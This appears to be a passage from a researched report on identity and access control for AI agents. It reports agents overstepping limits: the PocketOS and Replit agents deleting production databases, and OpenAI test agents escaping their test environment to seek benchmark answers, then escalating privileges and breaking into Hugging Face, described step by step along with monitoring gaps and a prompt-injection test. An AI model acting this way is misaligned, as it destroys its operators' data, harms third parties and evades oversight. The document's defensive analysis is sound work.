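Amazon blamed access controls for the Kiro disruption, and a similar argument can be made about PocketOS. Crane blames Railway for the token's power, the missing confirmation and the backups, and Cursor for advertising protections that did not work, but defers the question of the model developer's responsibility. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. That doesn't quite match Crane's account, in which PocketOS had put the agent to work in staging and did not know that the token could delete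 a volume. Railway would accept the agent's requests to production, but nobody at PocketOS had decided to give it that access.

The loss had no single cause, because any one of several missing safeguards would have prevented it. The database would have survived if the model had stopped to ask, if the token had been unable to delete volumes, or if PocketOS had not left the token in a readable file. With an off-site backup under its own control, PocketOS could have restored the data after the deletion.

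A better way to assign blame is to ask who knew about the danger and could easily have reduced it. Railway knew what its tokens could do and that its API lacked the undo period its website had, and it added one within days. Anthropic had published evidence that Opus 4.6 used other people's tokens. PocketOS could have found the warning about backups in Railway's documentation, but it had less reason than Railway to expect that a token for web addresses could delete a database. By that standard, Railway bears the largest share of the blame, at least for how much damage a single request could do.

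Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same disruption by hand. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, perhaps by mistake. But companies tolerate engineers' broad permissions because engineers seldom misuse them, so they rely partly on engineers' restraint to control access. Someone who finds a colleague's password in a file usually understands that it isn't theirs to use. If an agent doesn't reliably act on the same understanding, permissions that were tolerable for the engineer are too broad for the agent.

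Narrower permissions can't help with some tasks. An agent whose job is to remove unused volumes must be able to delete volumes, so the company depends on the model to pick the right ones. Better models reduce that risk, and the fall from 39% to about 3% suggests that training can make a large difference, unless most of the fall came from models suspecting they were being tested.

But better models also get more access. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Training has made failures less likely, but a single failure could now do more damage. If a model fails at a rate $p$ and the average failure does damage $D$, the expected damage per task is $pD$. The fall in destructive actions from 25% to 0.8% divides $p$ by about 31,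 so the expected damage still rises if the new model's access makes the average failure more than 31 times as damaging. Moving an agent from a test database to a company's hosting account could easily increase the damage by that much.

Instructions are an easy safeguard to add, and Siren's results suggest that describing the limits clearly prevents most attempts to cross them. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted covered git commands but not stray tokens, so a more specific rule might have helped. But Lemkin's instruction at Replit was clear, and the agent still deleted the database. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be built into the token system and the interface that carries out the deletion.

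## What did the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show about credentials?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They used software flaws to get in, then moved between systems mostly with valid credentials and rights that Hugging Face had already granted to its own software.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They left their test environment, reached the internet and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this, and no person directed the individual steps.

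### The shared credential at OpenAI

Agents in OpenAI's research environment often need software packages, so the company ran an internal package service for them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that many research workloads, such as training runs and tests, shared one credential for this service. The credential was only for reading packages.

On 26 June, agents used a flaw in the service to turn the shared credential into an administrator token. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, which let them get back in without the token. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents kept using their access until 4 July, when their activity made the service unavailable.

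OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. Over that day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Narrower rights would probably not have prevented the escalation, because the flaw turned a read-only credential into an administrative one. Separate credentials for each workload might not have prevented it either, but they would have made it easier to identify the workload responsible and cut off only that one.

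Some later attempts to regain administrator rights failed, but on 13 July agents used a different flaw to steal the service's signing key, the secret it uses to mark tokens as genuine. They then made their own administrator token. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make one too. Short-lived tokens are little protection against someone with the signing key, who can make a new token whenever the old one expires.

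### The order of access at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given its agents the package-service credential, but the agents had to find or steal the credentials they used at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two ways in, both through the software that processes users' datasets. Many copies of that software, called workers, run on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster.

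The times below come from OpenAI, except for the time of the database login, 19:59 on 11 July, which comes from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Some steps overlapped because the agents pursued several routes at once.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 users' access tokens | Valid credentials exposed in a public dataset |
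| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker's settings, including secrets | A software flaw |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a worker | A software flaw |
| 11 July, 19:59 | Access to an internal database | A valid password from the worker's settings |
| 11 July | Tokens for other service accounts | Rights already granted |
| Around midnight | Administrator rights over a cluster | A valid credential for an internal access tool |
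| 12 July, 22:59 | Entry to the company's private network | A valid key |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code | Valid credentials |

Hugging Face published a replay of 17,613 reconstructed actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day, with 7,677, or 44%, on 11 July. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026). The true total may be higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

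By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrative access in less than 13 hours.

### From a public token to a database login

The 14 user tokens allowed their holders to write to Hugging Face, for example by uploading a dataset. Read-only tokens would not have allowed this, and short-lived tokens might have expired before the agents found them. But ordinary users can upload datasets, so the agents could perhaps have opened their own account instead. Better control of these tokens would have protected their owners more than it would have protected Hugging Face.

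The agents then uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in the worker, making it return its own settings along with production credentials. Like the retailer's coding agent with its project folder, they had found secrets by reading a file, before running any commands on Hugging Face's machines. Restricting the user tokens would have stopped this only if it had blocked uploads, and the direct remedy was to fix the flaw. Giving the worker fewer and narrower credentials would also have reduced the damage.

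One of those settings was a fixed password for an internal database. The agents used it more than 15 hours after the first disclosure, so if the password had changed every hour, their copy would have been out of date by then. However, they had been able to run commands on a worker since 16:07 and could probably have read the current password there. Changing the password more often would have helped only if the agents had still been limited to the old copy.

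A separate database account with narrower rights could have limited what the agents read, but the worker still needed enough access to do its job. OpenAI describes the database results as limited and does not report that the agents gained administrator rights over the database itself. Hugging Face found that the only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset service, according to passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

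### From a worker to the cluster

As on Vertex AI, programs could fetch a credential from the cloud's metadata service, and the agents did so from the workers they controlled. Here the credential was a temporary one for the machine's own identity. In one case, it let an agent read information about its own machine and worker. The agent could go no further by this route because the credential's rights were narrow, and the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

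Other agents got further by using the machine's identity to request tokens for different service accounts. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, trackr.live's outside analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, explains that these accounts belonged to a storage driver, which connects programs to their disks. The cluster issued the tokens through a documented function, and they were valid for 24 hours.

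The storage driver was allowed to start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped it from starting one with full access to the underlying machine. The agents started such a program, took control of the machine and spread to eleven machines in total. They didn't need another software flaw because Hugging Face had granted the driver permission to start programs.

Narrower rights would probably have stopped this step. The driver's tokens would have been much less useful without permission to start programs across the cluster, and a rule against programs with full access to their machine would have blocked the one the agents started. Shorter-lived tokens would have made little difference, because the agents could request new ones as long as they controlled a machine.

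Restricting where a token works would not have been enough either. A token can specify its audience, the services that should accept it, so that other services reject it. But trackr.live points out that whoever requests a token through this function can also choose its audience. An audience limit helps when someone steals an existing token, but here the agents could request new ones.

The agents also read secrets stored in the cluster, including 136 keys kept in one place. One secret was the credential for an internal tool that manages access to clusters. Hugging Face used this credential in more than one cluster, and it gave full administrator rights. According to noze, the tool's account had those rights because of a set-up error.

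Correcting that error would have stopped the agents from becoming administrators with this credential. A separate credential for each cluster would have limited the theft to one cluster. Either measure might only have delayed the agents, which already controlled several machines and could search them for other credentials.

### How many clusters came under administrator control

The best-supported count of clusters the agents controlled is two. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's timeline shows them gaining administrative control of both within one second. That speed makes sense if the same credential worked in both.

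The summary in OpenAI's report lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a highly privileged program in another, but elsewhere the report describes administrative and machine-level access across "multiple" clusters. The difference may be partly one of definition, because someone who can start a program with full access to its machine controls that machine but doesn't necessarily have an administrator's rights over the rest of the cluster.

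Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company had finished its assessment, describes the agents' movement into "several internal clusters" but does not specify what rights they had in each. The stolen access-tool credential also let the agents list about 54 clusters or other destinations, although listing a destination did not give them control of it. The 6,280 "clusters" in Hugging Face's replay are groups of related actions, not computing clusters.

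### The private network and the source code

The 136 keys included one for adding machines to Hugging Face's private network. Tailscale, which makes the networking software, says the agents used this key to add 181 machines and did not exploit any flaw in its product. The key was long-lived and reusable. A single-use key would have admitted one machine instead of 181, although one might have been enough to reach the source code.

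The agents took the network key at 20:18 on 11 July, nearly 27 hours before they used it to join the network. A key that lasted an hour would have expired by then. But the agents were still collecting credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 12 July, so they might have found a new key. Expiry dates work best against an intruder who has lost access to where the credentials are stored.

Tailscale argues that the store should not have contained long-lived keys that a program could read. It suggests sending requests through an intermediary that adds the key, so the program never receives it. Tailscale sells a product that does this. Its claim that the product would have protected all 136 keys assumes that Hugging Face had fully deployed it. An agent controlling a program might still have sent requests through the intermediary, but it could not have taken the keys elsewhere.

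The agents also obtained a signing key at Hugging Face, used it to make identity tokens, and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account with one of them. As at OpenAI, shorter-lived tokens would not have helped. Hugging Face could have kept the key in a system that signs tokens without revealing it. trackr.live warns that this isn't enough if a compromised program can get the system to sign anything, so the system must also check which user, service and period each token is for.

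To reach the source code, the agents used credentials belonging to software that had permission to read and change a small group of internal repositories. Read-only access would have prevented the changes but not the downloads. A separate credential for each repository might have limited the downloads, if the agents could not find them all in one place.

The agents changed one private repository and proposed another change, which triggered an automated process that ran their code. OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release or production. trackr.live attributes this partly to a rule that blocked malicious edits to build scripts, the instructions for turning source code into running software. The agents had valid write permission, but the rule also checked the edits they tried to make.

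### Agents trained and tested for hacking

The intrusion can't show how often an ordinary office or coding agent would behave this way. ExploitGym's tasks require models to break into software, and OpenAI had disabled production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model, a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, was trained to be persistent. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

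Some tasks may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents doing ordinary work have also looked for credentials when stuck, as at PocketOS, but they don't usually have a hacking task and this much time to work on it.

These unusual conditions matter less for judging Hugging Face's access controls. In the passages that skybrian quotes, the company acknowledges that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, including overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The storage driver had too many rights, no matter who controlled it. The agents had the advantage of being able to keep looking after thousands of failed attempts, so an excess right is risky to leave in place even if it seems hard to find.

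### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. The company describes stricter rules on what its clusters will run, which could block the kind of program the agents started through the storage driver. The disclosure does not mention narrower rights for the driver or separate credentials for each cluster, but the company's later timeline lists narrow trust boundaries and short-lived credentials as priorities.

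A stolen credential can still be used after it is replaced, until every system rejects it. Hugging Face replaced its signing key, but according to trackr.live, services may keep accepting tokens signed with an old key until they update their lists of trusted keys. Replacing a credential also doesn't remove excessive privileges if the new one has the same rights.

On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and blocked its research workloads from using the package service. It later removed the service from the research environment. It also shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

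OpenAI's longer-term plan relies mainly on isolation, monitoring and changes to model training. High-risk workloads now run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions. The report calls least privilege vital, but the plan does not include a separate identity for each workload. If a service again gives many workloads the same credential, isolation will limit where they can use it, but the service still won't be able to tell the workloads apart.

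OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

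## Whose identity should an agent use?

At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for the package service, which made it harder to identify the workload behind the attack. A company that connects an agent to a database faces a similar problem, because it must choose which identity the agent uses for its requests. The agent can use its user's credential, sign in with its own account, or present a token that names both the user and the agent.

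### Three designs

Suppose the retailer's assistant, now called order_assistant, queries the orders table for Dana.

| | Dana's credential | The agent's own account | A delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the database sees | Dana | order_assistant | Dana, with order_assistant acting for Dana |
| What the log records | Dana | order_assistant | Both names, if the system that checks the token logs them |
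| How to stop only the agent | Replace Dana's credential everywhere else | Disable the account | Refuse new tokens to the agent |
| What typically goes wrong | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from Dana's | Anyone who can reach the agent can use its rights | A system further along drops one of the names |

Letting an agent use the user's credentials takes the least work. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that giving agents personal and work credentials quickly became common. An agent on a developer's laptop often has the developer's access without being given any credentials, because it runs under the developer's account.

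If 300 orders are cancelled overnight and the log names Dana, neither Dana nor the company can prove whether Dana or the agent cancelled them. Banks and hospitals in particular need records that people can't plausibly deny later. The retailer also can't let Dana cancel orders while blocking the agent from doing so, because both use Dana's name in the database and so have the same permissions.

The retailer may also encounter this design when customers send their own agents to its shop. As NIST points out, a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is working on agent credentials that would be tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

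Giving the agent its own account makes its actions easy to find in the log, provided no other program shares the account. It also suits work that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly stock count. But when the agent answers questions for many people, the database can't identify who asked, and the agent can become a confused deputy.

A delegated token identifies both the person and the agent, so the retailer can apply rules to either one or to the pair. It is usually the best of the three designs for work that a user starts, but it needs more parts to work correctly.

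### How token exchange works

The standard way to get such a token is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in the internet standard RFC 8693. It adds a procedure to OAuth by which software trades one token for another. For Dana's question, it would work like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token about Dana, called the subject token. The token may include a field, may_act, that names order_assistant as a program allowed to act for Dana.
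2. The agent's software obtains a token that identifies order_assistant, called the actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorisation server, proves its own identity, and states where it wants to use the new token and for what.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether order_assistant may act for Dana. It can refuse, or grant less than the software requested.
5. The server returns a new token, normally with its lifetime, and must state the granted scope if it differs from the requested one.
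6. The software presents the new token to the orders service, a program in front of the database, which checks the token before running the query.

The software around the model can do all of this, so the model never has to see a token. The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "order_assistant" },
  "aud": "orders-service",
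  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1793610300
}
```

The "sub" field names the subject, Dana, and "act" names the actor, order_assistant. The retailer's login system issued the token ("iss") for the orders service ("aud"). The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:05 UTC on 2 November 2026. The authorisation server signs the token, so the agent can't change a field without invalidating the signature.

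If the software leaves out the actor token, the new token can name only Dana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the orders service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, which makes it safer than Dana's password, but the log still doesn't show which of them acted. The standard also lets the authorisation server determine whether to include both names, so a company that adopts token exchange may still be unable to tell its agents from its staff.

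The server also needs to check the software's identity in step 3. Otherwise, someone who steals Dana's token can trade it for tokens that work on other systems.

### Limits on a token

RFC 8707 lets software specify which service a token is for. The authorisation server can then record that service as the token's audience, and any other service should reject the token. If order_assistant's token leaks, the thief can't use it on the payroll system, as long as that system checks the audience.

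Software can undo much of this benefit by requesting too much at once. Suppose the agent needs to read from the orders service and write to the reports service. If it requests one token with both scopes for both services, it is asking for all four combinations of scope and service, as Jones and colleagues explain, including the right to write to the orders service. Two separate tokens would carry only the two rights it needs.

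A scope such as "orders:read" is also a blunt description of a task. RFC 9396, known as Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the single word with a structured description. For Dana's question, the request could include:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "order_data",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["orders", "shipments"]
}]
```

The retailer could add a field that limits the request to October. It would have to define what the field means and write the code to enforce it, because the standard supplies only the format.

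Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. With each request, the software sends a fresh signature that covers the type of request, the address and the time. Someone who copies the token from a log but doesn't have the key can't produce that signature.

A token of this kind might have stopped the PocketOS agent, which found its token in an unrelated file, if the company had kept the key somewhere else. It would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents controlled whole machines and could have used any keys on them. None of the three standards helps with an ordinary database password, such as the one for shop_owner in the retailer's project folder, because it has no audience, scope or key.

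### The overlap rule

A token with two names doesn't settle what its holder may do. The safest rule is to allow only actions that the user may take, that the agent may take and that the task requires. If $U$, $A$ and $T$ are these three sets of rights, the agent's effective authority $E$ should be their overlap:

$$E = U \cap A \cap T$$

Suppose Dana's manager has permission to read 12 of the 40 tables in the retailer's database, and the company allows the agent to read 30. Answering the manager's question requires two tables, orders and shipments, which both the manager and the agent can read.

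| Rights that the system checks | Tables the agent can read | Tables beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's | 12 | 10 |
| The agent's | 30 | 28 |
| The manager's and the agent's | 2 to 12 | 0 to 10 |
| The manager's, the agent's and the task's | 2 | 0 |

The third row is a range because the overlap depends on which tables are in each set. The overlap is at most 12, the manager's total. It is at least 2, because 12 and 30 add up to 42 and there are only 40 tables.

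If the manager were not allowed to read shipments, the overlap would shrink to one table, and the agent couldn't answer the question and should report the missing permission. If a developer had the software retry with the agent's own account instead, the error would go away, but the agent would bypass the limits on the manager's access.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, calls delegation "attenuated" when it passes on only part of a person's permissions. The token-exchange standard permits this but doesn't require any system to calculate the overlap between the person's permissions and the agent's. An orders service that reads the "sub" field and ignores "act" would let the agent read all 12 of the manager's tables, even if the agent's own list excluded some of them. The overlap may also have to be calculated in two places, because the authorisation server holds the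 scopes while only the database holds the rules for which rows each person may see.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP forbids a tool server from forwarding the token it receives from an agent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another protected service needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required agents to name the intended server when they request a token, and the July 2026 version keeps that rule even when the authorisation server doesn't support it.

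The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens. A service that receives a forwarded token may log the request under the wrong identity. It may also treat the token as already checked by the tool server when it was not. If agents could use the same token directly on the service behind the tool server, they could bypass the tool server's monitoring and request limits.

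The same document covers a related problem with consent. A tool server may use one fixed identity to connect to an outside service, whichever agent program is calling. Once Dana approves that identity, the outside service may skip the approval page next time, even if the new request comes from an attacker's program. The tool server must therefore get Dana's approval for each program separately and name the program on its own approval page.

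These rules stop services from forwarding a token to one another, but they don't ensure that Dana's identity reaches the database. A tool server can validate Dana's token and then sign in to PostgreSQL as reports_app without breaking the rules, because it doesn't forward the token. Its developers would have to add something like token exchange to preserve Dana's identity.

### Identities from the cloud platforms

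Microsoft, Amazon and Google all introduced identities made for agents in 2025. In Microsoft's Entra ID, an administrator creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credential and obtains tokens for its agents, which can act for a signed-in user or under their own identities. Sharing a credential leaves fewer secrets to protect, but anyone who steals it could act as every agent made from that blueprint. The permissions of Agent ID Administrator, Microsoft's role for managing these identities, also turned out to cover much more than agents.

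Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore gives each agent a workload identity, meaning an identity for a running program. AgentCore can issue the agent a token that represents both the agent and its user. The agent's software uses this token to fetch credentials for outside services from a vault. The vault keeps these credentials separately for each pair of user and agent, so an agent working for Dana shouldn't receive the manager's credentials.

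Google lets customers give an agent on Vertex AI its own identity instead of the shared service agent that Unit 42 examined. Google ties the agent's tokens to a certificate, which serves much the same purpose as DPoP.

All three make it easier to avoid shared accounts within the provider's own cloud. They help little with a database elsewhere that accepts a stored password, because that database can identify only the account the password belongs to.

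### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend in their May 2026 guidance that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The guidance has four chapters of best practices covering an agent from design to daily use, and the table gives only the advice most relevant to identity and access.

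| Chapter | Advice on identity and access |
|---|---|
| Designing | Keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent or key that is not in it |
| Developing | Forbid agents to change their own privileges, and allow delegation only with approval or with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants |
| Deploying | Widen access in stages, and give agents no write access to logs |
| Operating | Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and log every change of identity or privilege |

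The agencies also want a central system to verify identity and authorisation at each request. They warn that if these are checked only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer holds. In an appendix, they recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

This advice is sound, but a retailer with one developer and a shared database login is unlikely to adopt all of it, and the guidance doesn't rank its measures by how much each would help. Giving each agent its own identity seems a sensible place to start, because without one a company can't separately log the agent's actions or withdraw its rights. The agencies are also more cautious about agents than many of the companies that use them. They advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rarely include changing a live customer database.

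NIST is still deciding what its project on agent identity should produce. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and is considering whether to build a demonstration. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of articles on agent identity.

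In *Back to the Future*, NIST argues that companies should build on the identity standards they already have. Short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience are available now, though NIST acknowledges that the standards will have to evolve for agents. But in its March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, said its members see a gap between the detailed answers that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

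### Shared database connections

Much of that gap lies between the last program that receives the user's identity and the database. Opening a connection takes time and memory, so many applications keep a small pool of connections open and reuse them for different users' requests. The retailer might have 500 users and 20 connections, all signed in as reports_app. Even if Dana's delegated token reaches the orders service intact, the service still queries the database as reports_app.

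Since version 18, PostgreSQL can accept OAuth tokens at login if an add-on validates them. But a session still acts as one role at a time, so if that role represents Dana, something else has to record the agent's involvement.

A common alternative is for the application to store the user's name in a session setting before each query, so that the row-level security rules can refer to it. This works with a pool, but the application has to clear the name afterwards. If it doesn't, the next person's query may run with Dana's access. PostgreSQL also lets ordinary roles change custom settings of this kind, so an agent that can write any query could replace Dana's name with the manager's and gain the manager's access. For such an agent, a separate login for each user is safer, even though it needs more connections.

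Connecting the logs is easier. The orders service can give each request a number, record it next to both names, and attach it to the database query. An investigator who finds a suspicious query by reports_app can then look up who asked for it. Without the number, the investigator must match the two logs by time, which is unreliable when several queries arrive in the same second. The number only helps with queries that go through the service.

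### Tasks that outlast the user's session

Suppose Dana asks the agent at 5 p.m. to check 40,000 deliveries and then goes home. The job takes nine hours. If each access token lasts an hour, the agent needs at least eight more after the first.

OAuth usually handles expiring access tokens with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect that token exchange usually won't produce a refresh token, but they allow it where the software must keep working after the user has left. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July revision of the Model Context Protocol documents how agents can request refresh tokens from some authorisation servers. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the server will issue one.

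Someone who steals a refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens, which brings back part of the problem that short-lived tokens were meant to solve. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as those on a user's own device, the Model Context Protocol requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token regularly. This limits how long a stolen copy is useful.

The agent's rights can also grow during a long task, because MCP advises agents to keep their old scopes when they request another. Tabata presents this as a way to support long-running work, and it does keep the agent from losing rights that it needs later. But an agent that needs four scopes one after another finishes with all four, although each step needed only one. That conflicts with the overlap rule if the retailer treats each step as a separate task.

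South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published by the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, includes lasting delegated authority among its example use cases. For Dana's deliveries, the retailer could avoid the refresh token by running the overnight job under the agent's own account, giving that account read access to two tables, and recording Dana's request. The database would no longer receive Dana's name, but nobody would have to store a credential that could be used to act as Dana all night.

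### Chains of agents

If order_assistant passes part of the work to another agent, report_writer, the new token can show the whole chain. The "act" field names report_writer, and a second "act" field inside it names order_assistant. Each further exchange can add another nested "act" field.

The orders service must ignore the inner names when it decides what to allow. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only", so the decision rests on Dana, report_writer and the token's other main fields, such as its scope. Suppose order_assistant may not read the refunds table but report_writer may. If Dana may read it too and the scope covers it, order_assistant can get refund data by asking report_writer. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to narrow the scope at each exchange, so that the result is the overlap of everyone's rights:

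$$E = U \cap A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n \cap T$$

where $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the rights of the agents in the chain. With this rule, adding an agent can never increase what the chain may do.

Engineers have proposed several ways to fill the gaps in the standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards offer useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and propose six formats that reveal different amounts of it.

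Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, so they may change or lapse. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November, and the June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. NIST also mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help narrow that authorisation at each step. A company that builds such a chain now will probably have to agree on a custom format with every service involved.

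### Taking rights back

Suppose Dana leaves the company and an administrator immediately cancels Dana's token. The agent may already have exchanged it for another. Under RFC 8693, an exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tie the two tokens together, so the new token can remain valid after the old one is cancelled. Some systems cancel the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it.

The new token can also outlast the one it came from. In the delegation example by Jones and colleagues, it expires about 59 minutes after the user's original token. If every exchange in a chain added that much, the third would produce a token that expires almost three hours after the original. An authorisation server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts its source, but this would interrupt some long tasks.

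Services could instead check a token with the authorisation server each time they receive it, so that a cancellation would take effect almost immediately. But every request would then depend on that server being available. A compromise is to give tokens very short lifetimes, such as the one minute used in one of the standard's examples. A service that never checks would then accept a cancelled token for at most about a minute.

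PostgreSQL checks a credential when a session begins, and it doesn't normally end the session when a token expires or someone changes a password. To remove an agent's access promptly, an administrator has to close its open sessions as well as block new ones.

### When the user really has the right

Even a perfect delegated token can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission that the user and the agent both have and the task requires. Suppose Dana's manager asks the agent to cancel 40 duplicate orders, and the agent misreads a date and tries to cancel 400. The manager and the agent are both allowed to cancel orders, and the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for the orders service, so the service carries out all 400 cancellations.

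The delegated token does help investigators afterwards, because the log records that the agent made the changes on the manager's behalf. They can look for similar mistakes in the agent's other tasks without suspecting everything the manager did that day.

In the Supabase demonstration, a token that named both the developer and the agent could have carried the same rights as service_role. The overlap rule's task limit could have stopped the leak, since listing support tickets doesn't require reading private tables or writing to a ticket. In the agencies' example, an employee asks an agent to delete firewall logs that the employee has no right to delete, so the rule's limit based on the user's rights would be enough.

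For the 400 cancellations, the retailer would need a control on the action itself, such as a policy check on each call or the manager's approval. NIST warns against relying heavily on approvals, partly because users tire of them. An agent can also use an approval request to ask for a password. If the manager enters it, the agent can act as the manager, without the delegated token's limits.

The token also has no effect on requests that don't use it. If the agent signs in with shop_owner's password instead, the database log records neither the manager nor the agent.

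## How can an agent's rights be limited to its task?

To limit an agent's rights, a company has to change what its systems accept from the agent. Neither a delegated token nor an instruction in the prompt stops an agent from signing in with shop_owner's password.

### Limits outside the model

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that security engineers usually build limits from components that behave the same way every time, and a language model does not.

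*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested a limit that holds even when the model fails. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what other programs on a machine can access. The researchers ran an agent in a compartment that let it call only the functions its task needed. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task, such as paying a bill, in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. The planted text led the model to try 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment, and the kernel refused every one.

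The compartment barely changed the model's behaviour, so the protection came from the kernel blocking function calls. But the kernel controlled only which functions the agent could call, so an agent that needs to make payments could still pay the wrong account.

### Database roles, views and row-level rules

The retailer's administrator can set similar limits with ordinary database features. The simplest way is to create a separate role for each kind of task. The coding agent already has the late_report role, and an agent that counts stock would get its own. If one of them misbehaves, the administrator can see in the log which role it used and disable that role without stopping the other agent.

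An agent's read-only access should come from the rights of its database role. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes new transactions read-only by default, but any role can switch it off, so an agent that writes its own queries can too. A restriction in the tool server can also fail, as the supposedly read-only server in Park's tests did. Even a role with no right to change a table may be able to change it by calling a function that runs with the rights of the function's owner. Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from disclosing what it reads.

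A view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, can limit what the agent reads. A role can have the right to read a view without any right to the tables underneath. Suppose the orders and shipments tables have 30 columns between them, and the report needs five. A view called late_orders could show only those five and leave out customers' names and addresses.

Views can also bypass row-level security. By default, PostgreSQL checks access to the underlying tables with the rights of the view's owner. If shop_owner owns those tables and creates late_orders, the view normally ignores their row-level rules, because a table's owner is exempt from them. The administrator can avoid this by assigning ownership of the view to a separate role that is subject to the rules.

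Row-level rules apply to the agent's role only if it does not own the table, inherit the owner's rights or have the attribute that bypasses the rules. The rules should also depend on the login role, not on a custom setting that the agent can change.

Production and staging need different passwords, and an agent that works in staging should be able to read only the staging password. The coding agent needs a place to test its correction, so the administrator could fill a staging copy of the database with invented orders and put the login for that copy in the project folder.

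The table shows how these changes affect the agent's effective authority in the 40-table example. Each row adds a change to those above it.

| Change | Production table rights within reach | Other production access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | The whole database server and the hosting account |
| late_report reads one view instead of two tables | 160 | The same, plus the view |
| shop_owner is no longer a member of shop_admin | 160 | An owner's powers over 40 tables, plus the view |
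| shop_owner has a new password, and the folder holds only a staging login | 0 | The view |

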